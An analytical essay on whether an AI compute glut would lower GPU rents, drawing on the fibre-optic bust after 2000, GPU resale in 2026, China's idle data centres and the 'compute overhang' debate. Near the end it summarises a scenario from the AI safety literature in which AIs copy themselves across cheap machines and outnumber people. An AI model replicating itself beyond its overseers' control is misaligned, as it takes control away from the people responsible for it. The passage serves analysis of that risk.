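People use more compute as it gets cheaper, and enough extra use will stop the price from falling further. The usual measure of this response is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price drops by 1%. Total spending is price times quantity, so a price cut raises spending only if the elasticity is greater than 1. If the elasticity is a constant E, cutting the price to a fraction p of its old level multiplies spending by p^(1 − E).

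Level 3 bet the company on demand for bandwidth (the capacity to carry data) rising sharply as its price fell. Silverman and Huntsberger report two versions of the bet, which differ more than they seem to. In one, halving the price would triple demand, an elasticity of about 1.6, and raise spending by half. In the other, each 1% price cut would add 3% to demand. At that elasticity of 3, halving the price would multiply demand by eight and spending by four.

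Elasticity also determines how far a given surplus pushes the price down. If the world has k times as many GPUs as customers would rent at full cost, the rent that fills them all is

full cost × k^(−1/E).

The GPU with a five-year life has a full cost of $2.15. If there are twice as many as customers want at that price, the rent falls to $1.39 with an elasticity of 1.6, about $1.08 with an elasticity of 1, and 54 cents with an elasticity of 0.5. If there are three times as many and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula gives 24 cents. That is below the shutdown price, so the rent would stop at 36 cents and owners would switch off nearly a fifth of the machines.

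No one knows the elasticity of demand for AI compute. Ramp's finding that the most enthusiastic business users slowed their spending as tokens got cheaper suggests it is not much above 1. But AI spending was also growing for reasons unrelated to price, which makes the effect of price hard to isolate.

### What slows the fall

Long leases delay GPU owners' losses when prices fall. Suppose 80% of GPUs are on five-year leases with evenly spread start dates. About 16% of all GPUs would then come up for renewal in the first year of a glut. Together with the 20% that are not on long leases, about 36% of capacity would be exposed to the new price that year.

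GPUs under contract can still reach the spot market, because a tenant with more than it needs can sublet them, as some AI developers already do. So the spot price falls anyway, and the tenant takes the loss. The further the price falls, the more the tenant could gain by renegotiating or defaulting.

A contract can also outlast the usefulness of what it covers. Around 2001, carriers still sold capacity on undersea cables for 25 years at a time. Odlyzko argued in *Internet growth* that such a contract was useful for only about three years. With traffic doubling annually, a customer would need a line nearly ten times as large after three years and would be unlikely to keep the old one.

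Cancelling orders reduces supply only slowly. In late 2000, according to Silverman and Huntsberger, fibre manufacturers took about 16 months to deliver, so cable ordered at the top of the boom would arrive well into the bust. New chip factories take even longer to build.

Retiring old chips would not clear a surplus soon, because most of the chips are too new. JPMorgan forecasts that nearly half of all the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 will ship in 2027. If chips last five years, even those shipped in 2025 will last until 2030.

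Electricity shortages help keep GPU rental prices up, because GPUs without power can't add to the supply of compute. They also push out old chips, because an owner with a fixed amount of power does better to use it on the machines that do the most work per watt.

Owners could also hold GPUs back to keep prices up. A small company would rarely profit from this. If a neocloud with 2% of the world's GPUs switched off half of them, it would lose half its rental income and cut world supply by only 1%, and its competitors would get nearly all the benefit. Hyperscalers have more reason to do it because each owns a much larger share. They can also use spare GPUs for their own products without revealing the surplus to the market.

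In 2002, Light Reading's *Solution for the Fiber Glut* asked whether bankrupt telecom carriers should turn off working lines to support prices. One of them, 360networks, said it had dropped some routes with no equipment on them but had not switched off any that were in use. Seth Libby, an analyst at the Yankee Group, thought switching lines off would be a waste, because the equipment that makes a fibre usable costs 10 to 20 times as much as the fibre. That money had already been spent, so a better reason to keep a working line on is that it costs little to run.

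### The fibre-optic glut after 2000

The telecom boom began in 1997 and the bust in 2000. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) trace the boom to changes in technology and regulation. Forecasts of the industry's future became highly uncertain and proved highly inaccurate.

The cost structure of a fibre network makes it easy to overbuild. Silverman and Huntsberger put the cost of a typical 18,000-mile American network at about $3 billion, more than 70% of it for digging the trench and laying the ducts and cable. Extra strands added little to the cost, so companies installed many more than they needed. A strand is "dark" until the owner adds the electronics that send light through it. Lighting one channel on a strand cost $90 million to $100 million, plus about $30 million a year for maintenance. As with a GPU, owners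 spent nearly all the money before serving their first customer, and carrying one more call or email then cost almost nothing beyond the fees of the local phone companies.

The builders expected many customers. Many people believed that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew more than twelvefold a year. Laser Focus World reports that an industry association later traced the claim to a 1997 press release from the telecom company WorldCom and a 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. Odlyzko, then at AT&T Labs, found that traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since gone back to doubling roughly once a year.

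Simple arithmetic should have been enough to disprove the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's internet users, generously put at 500 million, would have been using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems with a maximum speed of 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

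According to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the potential capacity of long-distance networks grew about 500-fold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. The miles of fibre grew fivefold, and better equipment could send 100 times as much through each strand.

Fourfold may look too low, since four yearly doublings make 16. But in 1997 the internet took up only 10% of the bandwidth on these networks. Voice calls took 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines took another 45% and were growing by 40%. After four years that gives

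0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ ≈ 4.0.

The builders believed an absurd growth rate for the internet and wrongly applied it to phone calls as well.

Spare network capacity also created little demand of its own. In December 1998 the Swiss academic network, SWITCH, tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States, and Odlyzko found only a brief and fairly small spurt in traffic. SWITCH enlarged the link several more times, but traffic kept growing at about 88% a year while capacity grew at 165%. Odlyzko attributes the steady growth rate to a complex mix of technology, economics and sociology. Users want quick responses, so as capacity gets cheaper they choose fast links that are idle most of the time.

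The Swiss evidence comes from one academic network, whose users probably didn't pay by the bit. Demand for AI might also respond faster to lower prices, because a program that calls a model a thousand times a day can call it two thousand times on the day the price halves, without anyone learning a new habit. Still, the Swiss case is a reason to doubt that cheap compute will create enough demand to use it all.

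### How much of the fibre was in use

Estimates of how much fibre was unused vary a lot, mostly because they measure different things. Silverman and Huntsberger report that less than 7% of all laid fibre was lit (in use) in 2000. Wired (2004) cites Stephan Beckert of the research firm TeleGeography, who put the share at about 11% by 2004 on routes between major cities in the United States and Europe. Laser Focus World cites a TeleGeography estimate that the lit fibres used only about 10% of their possible channels, which would put the network at around 1% of its potential capacity.

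In March 2001 the investment bank Merrill Lynch published an estimate that 3% of available network capacity was in use, which many people misread. Two of its analysts explained in Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) that this was the average share carrying traffic at any moment. It made no allowance for busy periods or for the roughly 40% of capacity that networks keep in reserve for breakdowns. In the late 1980s, long before the telecoms glut, the average was only about 15%. Compared with that average, the network of 2001 was about five times too big, far less than the thirty-three times implied by assuming that all capacity should be in use.

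The same caution applies to AI. A half-empty data centre, or a site with power and no chips, is more like dark fibre than like an idle GPU. Fibre manufacturers denied there was a glut by distinguishing dark fibre from lit fibre, for which supply and demand were much closer to balance.

TeleGeography found that rents on long-distance lines fell by an average of 70% in the two years to 2002, according to Light Reading. A year's lease of one standard line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million to $200,000. In April 2002 TeleGeography thought that the worst was over. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reported that prices were already at or below cost, so the surplus seemed unlikely to push them lower.

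Wired reports that in the year to mid-2004 bandwidth prices fell by another 55% between American cities and 49% between European ones, even though internet traffic more than doubled. "Carriers keep finding ways of redefining cost," Beckert said. Better equipment was making transmission cheaper, and carriers were shedding their debts in bankruptcy, then competing with companies that still had theirs. Anyone who had assumed in 2002 that prices couldn't fall below full cost would have lost a lot of money by 2004.

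Beckert put the fall in price over four years at more than 90%. Level 3 had planned for almost exactly this, because it expected the price to halve every year, which is a 94% cut over four years. But it misjudged how demand would respond. If demand had tripled with each halving, spending would have risen fivefold over the four years. Internet traffic only roughly doubled each year, so spending on it would have stayed about level, and Odlyzko's evidence suggests that much of that growth in traffic would have happened without the price cuts.

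### Who bought the cable, and when it filled up

Global Crossing, which had built a network across several continents, was once worth more than $50 billion. By 2002 it was bankrupt and owed $12.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Crossing to Be Sold at Bargain-Basement Price*. Singapore Technologies Telemedia paid $250 million for 61.5% of it, and Converge Digest (2003) reports that the company came out of bankruptcy with $200 million of debt. That values the whole business, including debt, at about $600 million, or about 15% of the nearly $4 billion that Light Reading reported the network cost to build.

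A buyer at that price can profit at rents that bankrupted the builder. If someone bought the $50,000 GPU new at the same discount and borrowed on the same terms, its full cost would fall from $2.15 an hour to about 63 cents. Bankruptcy thus lowers the price at which the surviving companies are willing to stay in business.

Other networks sold at steeper discounts. Light Reading reports that Columbia Ventures bought 360networks' transatlantic cable, once valued at $770 million, for $17 million. Tyco's undersea network had a market value of more than $3 billion at the height of the bubble. VSNL, an Indian company, bought it in 2004 for $130 million, according to techpartner.news' *India's Tata Group acquires Tyco Network at bargain price* (2004). The purchase included 60,000 kilometres of cable, according to Business Standard's *VSNL acquires Tyco for $130 million*. Another Indian company,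 Reliance, had already bought the cable company FLAG Telecom for $211 million. Universities benefited too. *Light at End of Fiber Slump* (2006) reports that a subsidiary of Internet2, the American research network, helped them buy more than 10,000 route miles of dark fibre, and that its buyers were hurrying because prices had begun to rise.

Predictions of when the glut would end had been all over the place. In 2002 one analyst warned Light Reading of a bandwidth shortage within a couple of years, and another said it might take 400 years to fill the cables under the Atlantic. The recovery varied by route. Prices were turning up by early 2006, but nobody laid a new transatlantic cable between 2003 and 2015, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*. Even in 2015 only about 20% of the potential capacity between New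 York and London was in use. (Improvements in the equipment at each end of a cable raise its potential, so this percentage can stay low for years while traffic grows.)

The empty ducts took even longer to fill. Most of them, including Level 3's, ended up with the telecom company Lumen. Telecom Ramblings' *Lumen Targets AI Fiber Demand With New Build Plans* (2025) describes Lumen pulling new fibre through ducts from the dot-com boom, 25 years on, to serve AI data centres. Level 3's ducts did eventually prove valuable, at least to their owner in 2025. Lumen has signed $13 billion of network deals with large technology companies, according to RCR Wireless News' *The dark days are over*.

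### What an AI data centre leaves behind

Owners can't hold surplus GPUs for 25 years until demand catches up. On Odlyzko's figures, potential fibre capacity outgrew demand by a factor of 125 between 1997 and 2001. Even if all demand had doubled every year after that, it would have taken seven years to catch up. A GPU is probably scrap after seven years, though a duct is still as good as new. Waiting out a GPU surplus is therefore worthwhile only if the surplus is small. If there were twice as many GPUs as customers wanted and demand doubled every year, the wait would be one year.

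Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions at University College London, goes further and denies that AI data centres are infrastructure at all. She told Transformer that railways, canals and the telegraph mattered because they let businesses reach far more customers. A bubble could be useful if it paid for a complete network before any of it was profitable. Data centres don't open up markets this way, because AI companies sell over the existing internet. Perez compares them to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants".

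This is a good reason to doubt that an AI bust would leave behind anything like the railways, but it is less useful for predicting price. A hydroelectric dam lasts longer than most cables and costs little to run, so a surplus of dams could keep electricity cheap for decades. Whatever we call them, GPUs can't do the same for compute, mainly because they become obsolete so fast.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, argues that AI data centres may have a shelf life of only three to five years and that their GPUs are poor at general computing, storage and backup. He also points out that many of the buildings are in remote places with cheap land and power, while most other kinds of computing work better close to the user. Transformer concludes that if funding for training large models ran out, many of these sites could become stranded assets, earning far less than they cost.

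A reader's comment under the Transformer article disputes the point about distance. A signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back. ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to produce the first token of an answer, so a remote site would add roughly a tenth to the wait. Live translation and voice calls might suffer, but few people would notice the delay in a written reply. The comment seems right for most of what people now do with AI. It doesn't show that the sites would suit ordinary computing, but they would need that work only if demand for AI collapsed. If people keep using more AI and the glut comes from building too much, the obvious use for the spare data centres is to run AI.

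The three-to-five-year figure also fits the chips better than the rest of the site. If each part of a data centre loses value steadily over the lifespan Kupperman gives it, the GPUs are worth nothing after five years, but the data centre as a whole is still worth about 41% of its original cost. A working grid connection may be worth more than it cost, because power takes so long to arrange.

All of that value depends on someone wanting to install new chips. Greenstein mentions a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories and now houses a data centre, but finds it much harder to imagine another use for a data centre in the middle of Louisiana. The most likely use is housing another generation of GPUs, if the next owner can buy the site cheaply enough and its power and cooling suit the new machines.

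## Who gets the spare compute

Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, is an early example of spare compute changing hands. Musk's AI company xAI built it for its own models. SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, could not make the site work for training them and rented all of it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month under a separate lease. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting compute to the two companies. Both were already among the world's largest users of compute.

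### Why GPUs are not interchangeable

SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three campuses working as one machine. But Colossus 1 is more than 10 miles from the other two and has ageing network equipment, so data took too long to pass between the sites, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 1 also mixes several generations of Nvidia chips. *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* (卜), an article on a Chinese financial site, explains that when a training job splits its work across mixed chips, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. SpaceX kept its newer and more uniform sites for itself.

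None of these problems would affect a tenant that wanted to run finished models, because it could put a separate copy on each group of matching chips and would not need to connect the site to another campus.

By a rough calculation, training a model takes far more memory than running it. At one byte per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters fills 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, so one server can just about run the model. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, which takes at least 15 of those servers, or 120 GPUs.

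Those 120 GPUs could hold the model but would take far too long to train it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so 20 trillion tokens of text would need

6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An H200 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the job would take about 4.2 million GPU-hours. It would run for four years on 120 GPUs, or 17 days on 10,000.

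The 10,000 GPUs also need a very fast network. If they sit in two buildings, the buildings have to exchange corrections to the model after every training step. At two bytes per parameter, the corrections for a trillion-parameter model come to 2,000 gigabytes, which a link carrying 400 gigabits a second would take 40 seconds to send. If computing each step takes ten seconds, the GPUs spend four-fifths of their time waiting.

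One way around this is DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, which lets distant groups of GPUs exchange results about 500 times less often. The researchers tested it only on models with up to 400 million parameters, and it may not work as well on models thousands of times larger. If it does work as well at that size, a glut would make much more training capacity usable, because scattered clusters are the easiest kind to find.

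The length of the lease matters too. Three free weeks on 10,000 GPUs would be enough for the 17-day training run if nothing went wrong, but would be a poor basis for a product that customers expect to keep working.

### The resale market of late 2026

In early December 2026, brokers described a small but growing market in GPUs that AI developers had rented and did not need. One well-known startup was reselling compute even though its AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month, according to *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Startups had signed long contracts while chips were scarce, and they keep paying between training runs, when many of the machines are idle.

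Suppose a startup rents 4,000 GPUs at $3 an hour and leaves them idle for three months of the year. The idle time costs it about $26 million, and subletting at half price would recover $13 million. If its rent already includes power and repairs, it gains from subletting at almost any price. An owner would shut its GPUs down once rental income no longer covered those expenses. Resale could therefore push short-term prices below what owners would accept, at least until the leases ran out.

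How far resale has lowered prices is unclear. Faisal reports that prices on some long-term leases fell 30% to 40% within a few weeks, but also cites TechCrunch's finding that the published price indexes were holding relatively steady. Both could be right, because the indexes rely mostly on data from neoclouds and may miss private deals between developers. Startups are also more likely to have small clusters to spare, which Musk said were getting cheaper. He added that SpaceX's average rent per GPU was rising, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026).

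Other surplus hardware is for sale outright. In July, Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100 and older A100 GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). By late November there were also unsold new servers, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Buyers of the used GPUs or the new servers need a building with enough power and cooling, which rules out many people who want a cheap GPU.

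Jasper Zhang, who runs the GPU company Hyperbolic, has proposed a market for reselling unused GPU reservations. The exchange operator CME plans cash-settled contracts that each represent 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. Zhang argues in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026) that a company could use one to protect itself against a change in rents and still be stuck with machines it doesn't need.

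Resale changes who can get compute without adding to the total supply. A startup with a small budget might rent 500 GPUs for six weeks from another startup when every cloud company would require a contract of at least three years. Large labs can use the resale market too. Faisal reports that Anthropic recently took over excess capacity that SpaceX's AI unit had bought, presumably at a steep discount.

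### What each taker lacks

Frontier labs will probably get first pick of any surplus. They can rent a whole site, they have engineers who can make use of hardware that is difficult to use, and they can switch machines between research and serving customers. Even companies with enormous data centres of their own are interested. SpaceX held talks over the summer about leasing capacity to Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

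The labs are the most likely to run short of cash. Anthropic has already promised to buy enormous amounts of compute. OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round in early December even after cutting its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Faisal cites. If AI revenue is lower than expected, the labs could become the largest sellers of spare compute. SpaceX has already both bought and sold compute, and Musk has warned its engineers that renting out its GPUs might pay better than using them to develop new AI.

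Younger labs would gain more from shorter leases than from lower rents. Leasing 10,000 GPUs for three years at $3 an hour each commits a lab to paying $788 million, while leasing the same cluster for two months costs $44 million. Halving the rent would halve either bill, but the shorter lease cuts the commitment by a factor of 18. A good team with $50 million could then attempt a training run for which it could not have reserved the GPUs in the summer of 2026.

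A young AI company would still need people who can keep 10,000 GPUs working together, and they are scarce. It would also need investors willing to fund it in the middle of an AI bust. Startups that lease capacity and resell it have found it hard to get enough, so some are buying chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. If a glut then made rents collapse, the startups that had bought chips would take the loss.

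Universities bought dark fibre cheaply after the telecom bust, but owning GPUs would suit them less well. Fibre lasts for decades and costs little to leave in the ground. A thousand donated GPUs would need about 2 megawatts of power and, at the illustrative running cost of 36 cents per GPU-hour, about $3.2 million a year. Most departments have neither the power nor the engineers. They would do better to rent for a few months at a time, which also fits how research grants work. A few hundred GPUs are enough to study open-weight models closely or train small ones. Academics who do that work now often wait for shared machines.

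Governments can usually find the money, but they buy slowly and struggle to match the salaries of AI engineers. Secret work also needs guarded buildings and vetted staff, so a bankrupt neocloud's cluster in another country may be useless for it at any price. (Buying capacity in order to rescue its owners is a different matter.)

Chinese companies are in almost the opposite position. They have good engineers, plenty of data and many customers, but American law keeps them from getting the best chips. According to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Chinese factories could make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. Many companies have therefore rented or built capacity abroad. In the Malaysian state of Johor, investment in data centres has reached $49 billion, about a third of it with Chinese backing.

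The American rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close that route. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify who is really using the chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

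A glut would make such rules harder to enforce, because a data center owner with half the racks empty and a loan payment due has a strong reason not to ask who is behind a shell company. During a shortage, an owner who turns away a suspicious customer can find another within a week.

### What happened to the crypto miners' GPUs

Two busts in cryptocurrency mining released large numbers of GPUs, so they test whether cheap hardware ends up being used for AI. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used to pay miners who competed to solve numerical puzzles with GPUs. Its price fell from about $1,400 in January 2018 to under $100 that December, and many miners sold their equipment. Both the price and mining later recovered. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system in which people secure the network by depositing coins, which immediately ended GPU mining on it.

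Just before the change, Ethereum miners were making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3080, a popular gaming card, could make just under 100 million, so the network was equivalent to about 9 million of those cards, although specialised mining chips that are useless for AI did part of the work. An RTX 3080 can do about a fifth as much AI arithmetic as an A100, then the standard chip for training large models. On paper, computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million A100s lost its main use in a day. The largest AI training runs of the time used tens of thousands of A100s.

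The leading AI labs went on buying data-centre chips rather than these cards, because memory and the speed of connections between chips matter as well as arithmetic. An RTX 3080 usually has 10 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 100 of them to hold the trillion-parameter model. Each card in a mining rig worked almost alone, and miners often connected it by a cheap cable carrying at most about 1 gigabyte a second. A100s in the same server can exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second.

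Most of the cards seem to have gone to gamers, to mining less valuable coins, or into storage. Some were used for small-scale AI work. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator released three weeks before Ethereum ended mining, could run on one gaming card, and rental sites let hobbyists use other people's cards by the hour. Nobody appears to have counted how many cards were used for AI, but the share that helped train a leading model must have been tiny.

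CoreWeave moved from cryptocurrency mining to AI by buying different chips. Commodity traders founded it in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, an Ethereum miner. It started renting GPUs to other people after the 2018 crash and took its present name in 2019. The volunteer research group EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter open-weight model released in February 2022, on 96 of CoreWeave's A100s in servers joined by a fast network. CoreWeave's mining cards would have been much worse for the job. The company's experience of running large numbers of hot, power-intensive GPUs was still useful, and it later borrowed heavily to buy many more of them.

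Bitcoin miners have even less hardware to offer, because their chips can only mine, but they do have sites to offer. One miner, TeraWulf, plans to sell $5 billion of bonds to build a 401-megawatt data centre in Kentucky for Anthropic. Keel Infrastructure sold 2,520 bitcoins in the third quarter of 2026 while shifting towards AI.

The AI chips of 2026 would be much easier to reuse than mining cards, because they already have the memory and, mostly, the networking that AI needs. The mining busts are therefore a better guide to what happens to the worst hardware in a glut than to the fate of a modern Blackwell cluster.

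### China's idle data centres

China is a closer comparison because its builders bought chips for AI. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were operating by early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that many new sites stood empty. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) gives the most widely repeated figure from Chen's report, a claim in Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused.

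That figure is hard to interpret. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese news site, criticises a similar 80% estimate for lumping ordinary data centres together with those built for AI. It also lists five different measures that people call "utilisation", and a centre could score 90% on one and 20% on another. The five are the share of rack space with equipment in it, the share of machines switched on, how hard the GPUs work, how much of that work advances a training run, and how much of the capacity earns money.

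According to a state research academy cited by 赛格大道, China had about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing available in 2025 (a card-hour is one chip for one hour) and used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The unused 2.4 billion card-hours equal about 270,000 chips sitting idle all year. That is a lot of unused capacity, even though some slack is normal in any data centre.

Most of the empty centres were the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Local officials had targets for investment, racks and theoretical computing power, while AI companies cared about the cost of getting work done. Builders chose remote areas for cheap electricity, but demand was shifting from training to inference, where customers wanted quick answers. *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, in Tom's Hardware, adds that many centres were out of date before they were fully running. 观察者网 argues that a poorly connected cluster of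 1,000 chips can do less useful work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

China's GPU rental market collapsed, according to Tom's Hardware, yet the biggest AI companies still could not get enough compute. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. A Shanghai data-network executive told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time", according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). So a large surplus did not automatically reach the companies most able to use it, even within one country where every local government was keen to find tenants.

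Construction continued despite the empty buildings. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. A research institute of the server maker Inspur estimated that average use was still only about 30%. A few places did very well. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap power and a short link to Beijing, has 12.5 gigawatts running or planned. The central government has started to monitor computing power across the country and is building a national network to share it, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Sharing should help with inference and small jobs, but it can't combine 20 remote clusters of mismatched chips into one good cluster.

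An American glut would probably waste less compute than China's, because American builders have more often had a particular tenant in mind and most of them buy similar Nvidia chips. The speculative American sites in remote places most resemble China's.

### How soon other people get strong models

Most people who want a strong model don't have to train one, because developers of open-weight models give theirs away. The best of these were about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, according to general benchmark scores analyzed by the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap was larger on cybersecurity, at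 six to seven months. Labs also have stronger models they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the real frontier than these figures show.

Besides chips, developers of open-weight models need good training data and a way to make money from a model that rivals can download and sell access to without having paid for the training. Cheaper compute lowers the cost of training, but it also lowers those rivals' cost of running the model. And if every developer can afford twice as much compute, the closed labs get twice as much too, so the lag between open and closed models need not shrink.

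But running a strong model would become much cheaper. The table shows what the two jobs from the earlier example would cost at four rental prices for an H200.

| Rent per GPU-hour | One copy running for a month (8 GPUs) | One training run (4.2 million GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| $6.53 (market, November 2026) | $38,000 | $27 million |
| $5.00 (SpaceX's offer for 2027) | $29,000 | $21 million |
| $2.15 (illustrative full cost) | $13,000 | $9 million |
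| $0.36 (illustrative shutdown price) | $2,100 | $1.5 million |

The training figures leave out failed runs, experiments and salaries, which can easily cost more than the final run. The figures for running a model are closer to the full cost. At the lowest rental price, a small company or university laboratory could run a private copy of a strong model all month for less than it pays one employee.

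A criminal gang could also rent spare compute. Criminals are mainly short of skilled people, and they have trouble renting under their own names, but they don't need a large cluster. At $5 per GPU-hour, eight H200s already cost only $40 an hour, which would not deter anyone planning a million-dollar fraud. A glut would matter more for crimes that need volume, such as holding thousands of scam conversations at once with victims who each lose a few hundred dollars. The company that trained an open-weight model can't see how a private copy is being used, and a compute provider desperate for customers may not check very carefully either.

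## Whether cheap compute produces a jump in capabilities

The fear that spare compute will make AI improve suddenly is older than the data-centre boom. It began as an argument about what would happen if the hardware for very capable AI was ready long before the software.

### Where the overhang argument came from

Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman presented an early version of this argument at a conference in October 2010. They argued that the suddenness of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems as capable as people design better ones, which design better ones still, depends on whether hardware or software had been holding researchers back. If it was hardware, the first such AI would need about the largest computer its makers could afford. They couldn't run many copies of it, and progress could go no faster than they could get more machines. But if the software took decades longer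 than the hardware, computers would be much better than the makers needed by the time they finished it. They could then run a great many copies at once, or very fast ones.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, concluded that human-level AI would be more dangerous if it came late, because it would come suddenly and most societies would be unprepared. Sandberg considered deliberately slowing the improvement of chips, but asked who would want to slow down Moore's law.

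Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the unused hardware a "computing overhang" in a 2012 paper. Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same thing in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), in a scenario where AIs copy themselves across cheap machines and soon outnumber people. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom argued that faster hardware progress is probably bad for the world. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, one of his reasons was that developers with plenty of hardware can build powerful AI by brute force, without understanding it well. Another was that cheap hardware gives a better chance to small projects, which he thought were less likely to care about safety.

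In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the compute overhang as a reason to move quickly. He wrote that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, came soon, there would probably be "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". LessWrong readers disagreed about whether this makes sense in response to *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, which quotes the passage. One pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would have spent far less on compute than they could, so the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman meant that after a ten-year delay, chips would be good enough to run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop.

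Altman later tried to raise money for chip factories, which would add to the world's compute. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticises this as inconsistent with the 2023 argument. The criticism is a little hasty, since more chips don't create an overhang if developers use them as they arrive. In a glut, though, developers don't use chips as fast as they arrive.

People who oppose a pause in AI development also use this argument, saying that chips would keep improving during the pause and developers would catch up in a rush when it ended. The argument applies less to milder proposals. TheZvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed a 2026 letter on pacing frontier AI, as saying that most signatories Ball knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Developers would keep putting new chips to use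 during such a slowdown.

### Why a glut is not like a pause

A simple model helps to separate the two cases:

effective compute = chips available × performance per chip × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency depends on how many operations a developer needs to reach a given result. If a new training method gives equally good results with half as many operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If a lab gets twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, and a method three times as efficient, it has 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9 times as much effective compute.

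In the usual story about a pause, the first two factors keep growing, but nobody may use them for a bigger training run. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. JPMorgan's figures imply that the number of chips shipped grew about 1.6-fold in 2026, so the rest of the growth would have to come from better chips. If the 2.5-fold annual growth continued through a five-year pause, developers would end it with about 98 times (2.5⁵) as much computing power as they had at the start.

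In a glut, nothing builds up in this way. The chips already exist, nobody forbids their use, and their owners badly need customers. Research into algorithms continues. Companies buy fewer chips or none, so the total number grows slowly, and each idle year uses up part of a chip's short working life. The spare compute is therefore worth most at the beginning.

The possible gain from a glut is also limited, unlike the gain from a pause. If 20% of the world's AI chips are idle, using them all raises the compute in use from 80% to 100%, an increase of a quarter. At the ordinary growth rate of 2.5 times a year, that is about three months of growth. A substantial jump would require someone to gather a lot of the spare compute in one place.

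### How much larger the biggest training run could get

Suppose the largest training run uses 3% of the world's installed AI compute. A slump frees 20%, and half of that is in clusters good enough for one developer to use in a single run. (Many clusters are too small or too poorly connected.) The largest run could then use 13% instead of 3%, so it would grow by a factor of

(3 + 20 × 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 4.3.

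At 2.5 times a year, growth of that size normally takes

ln 4.3 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 1.6 years.

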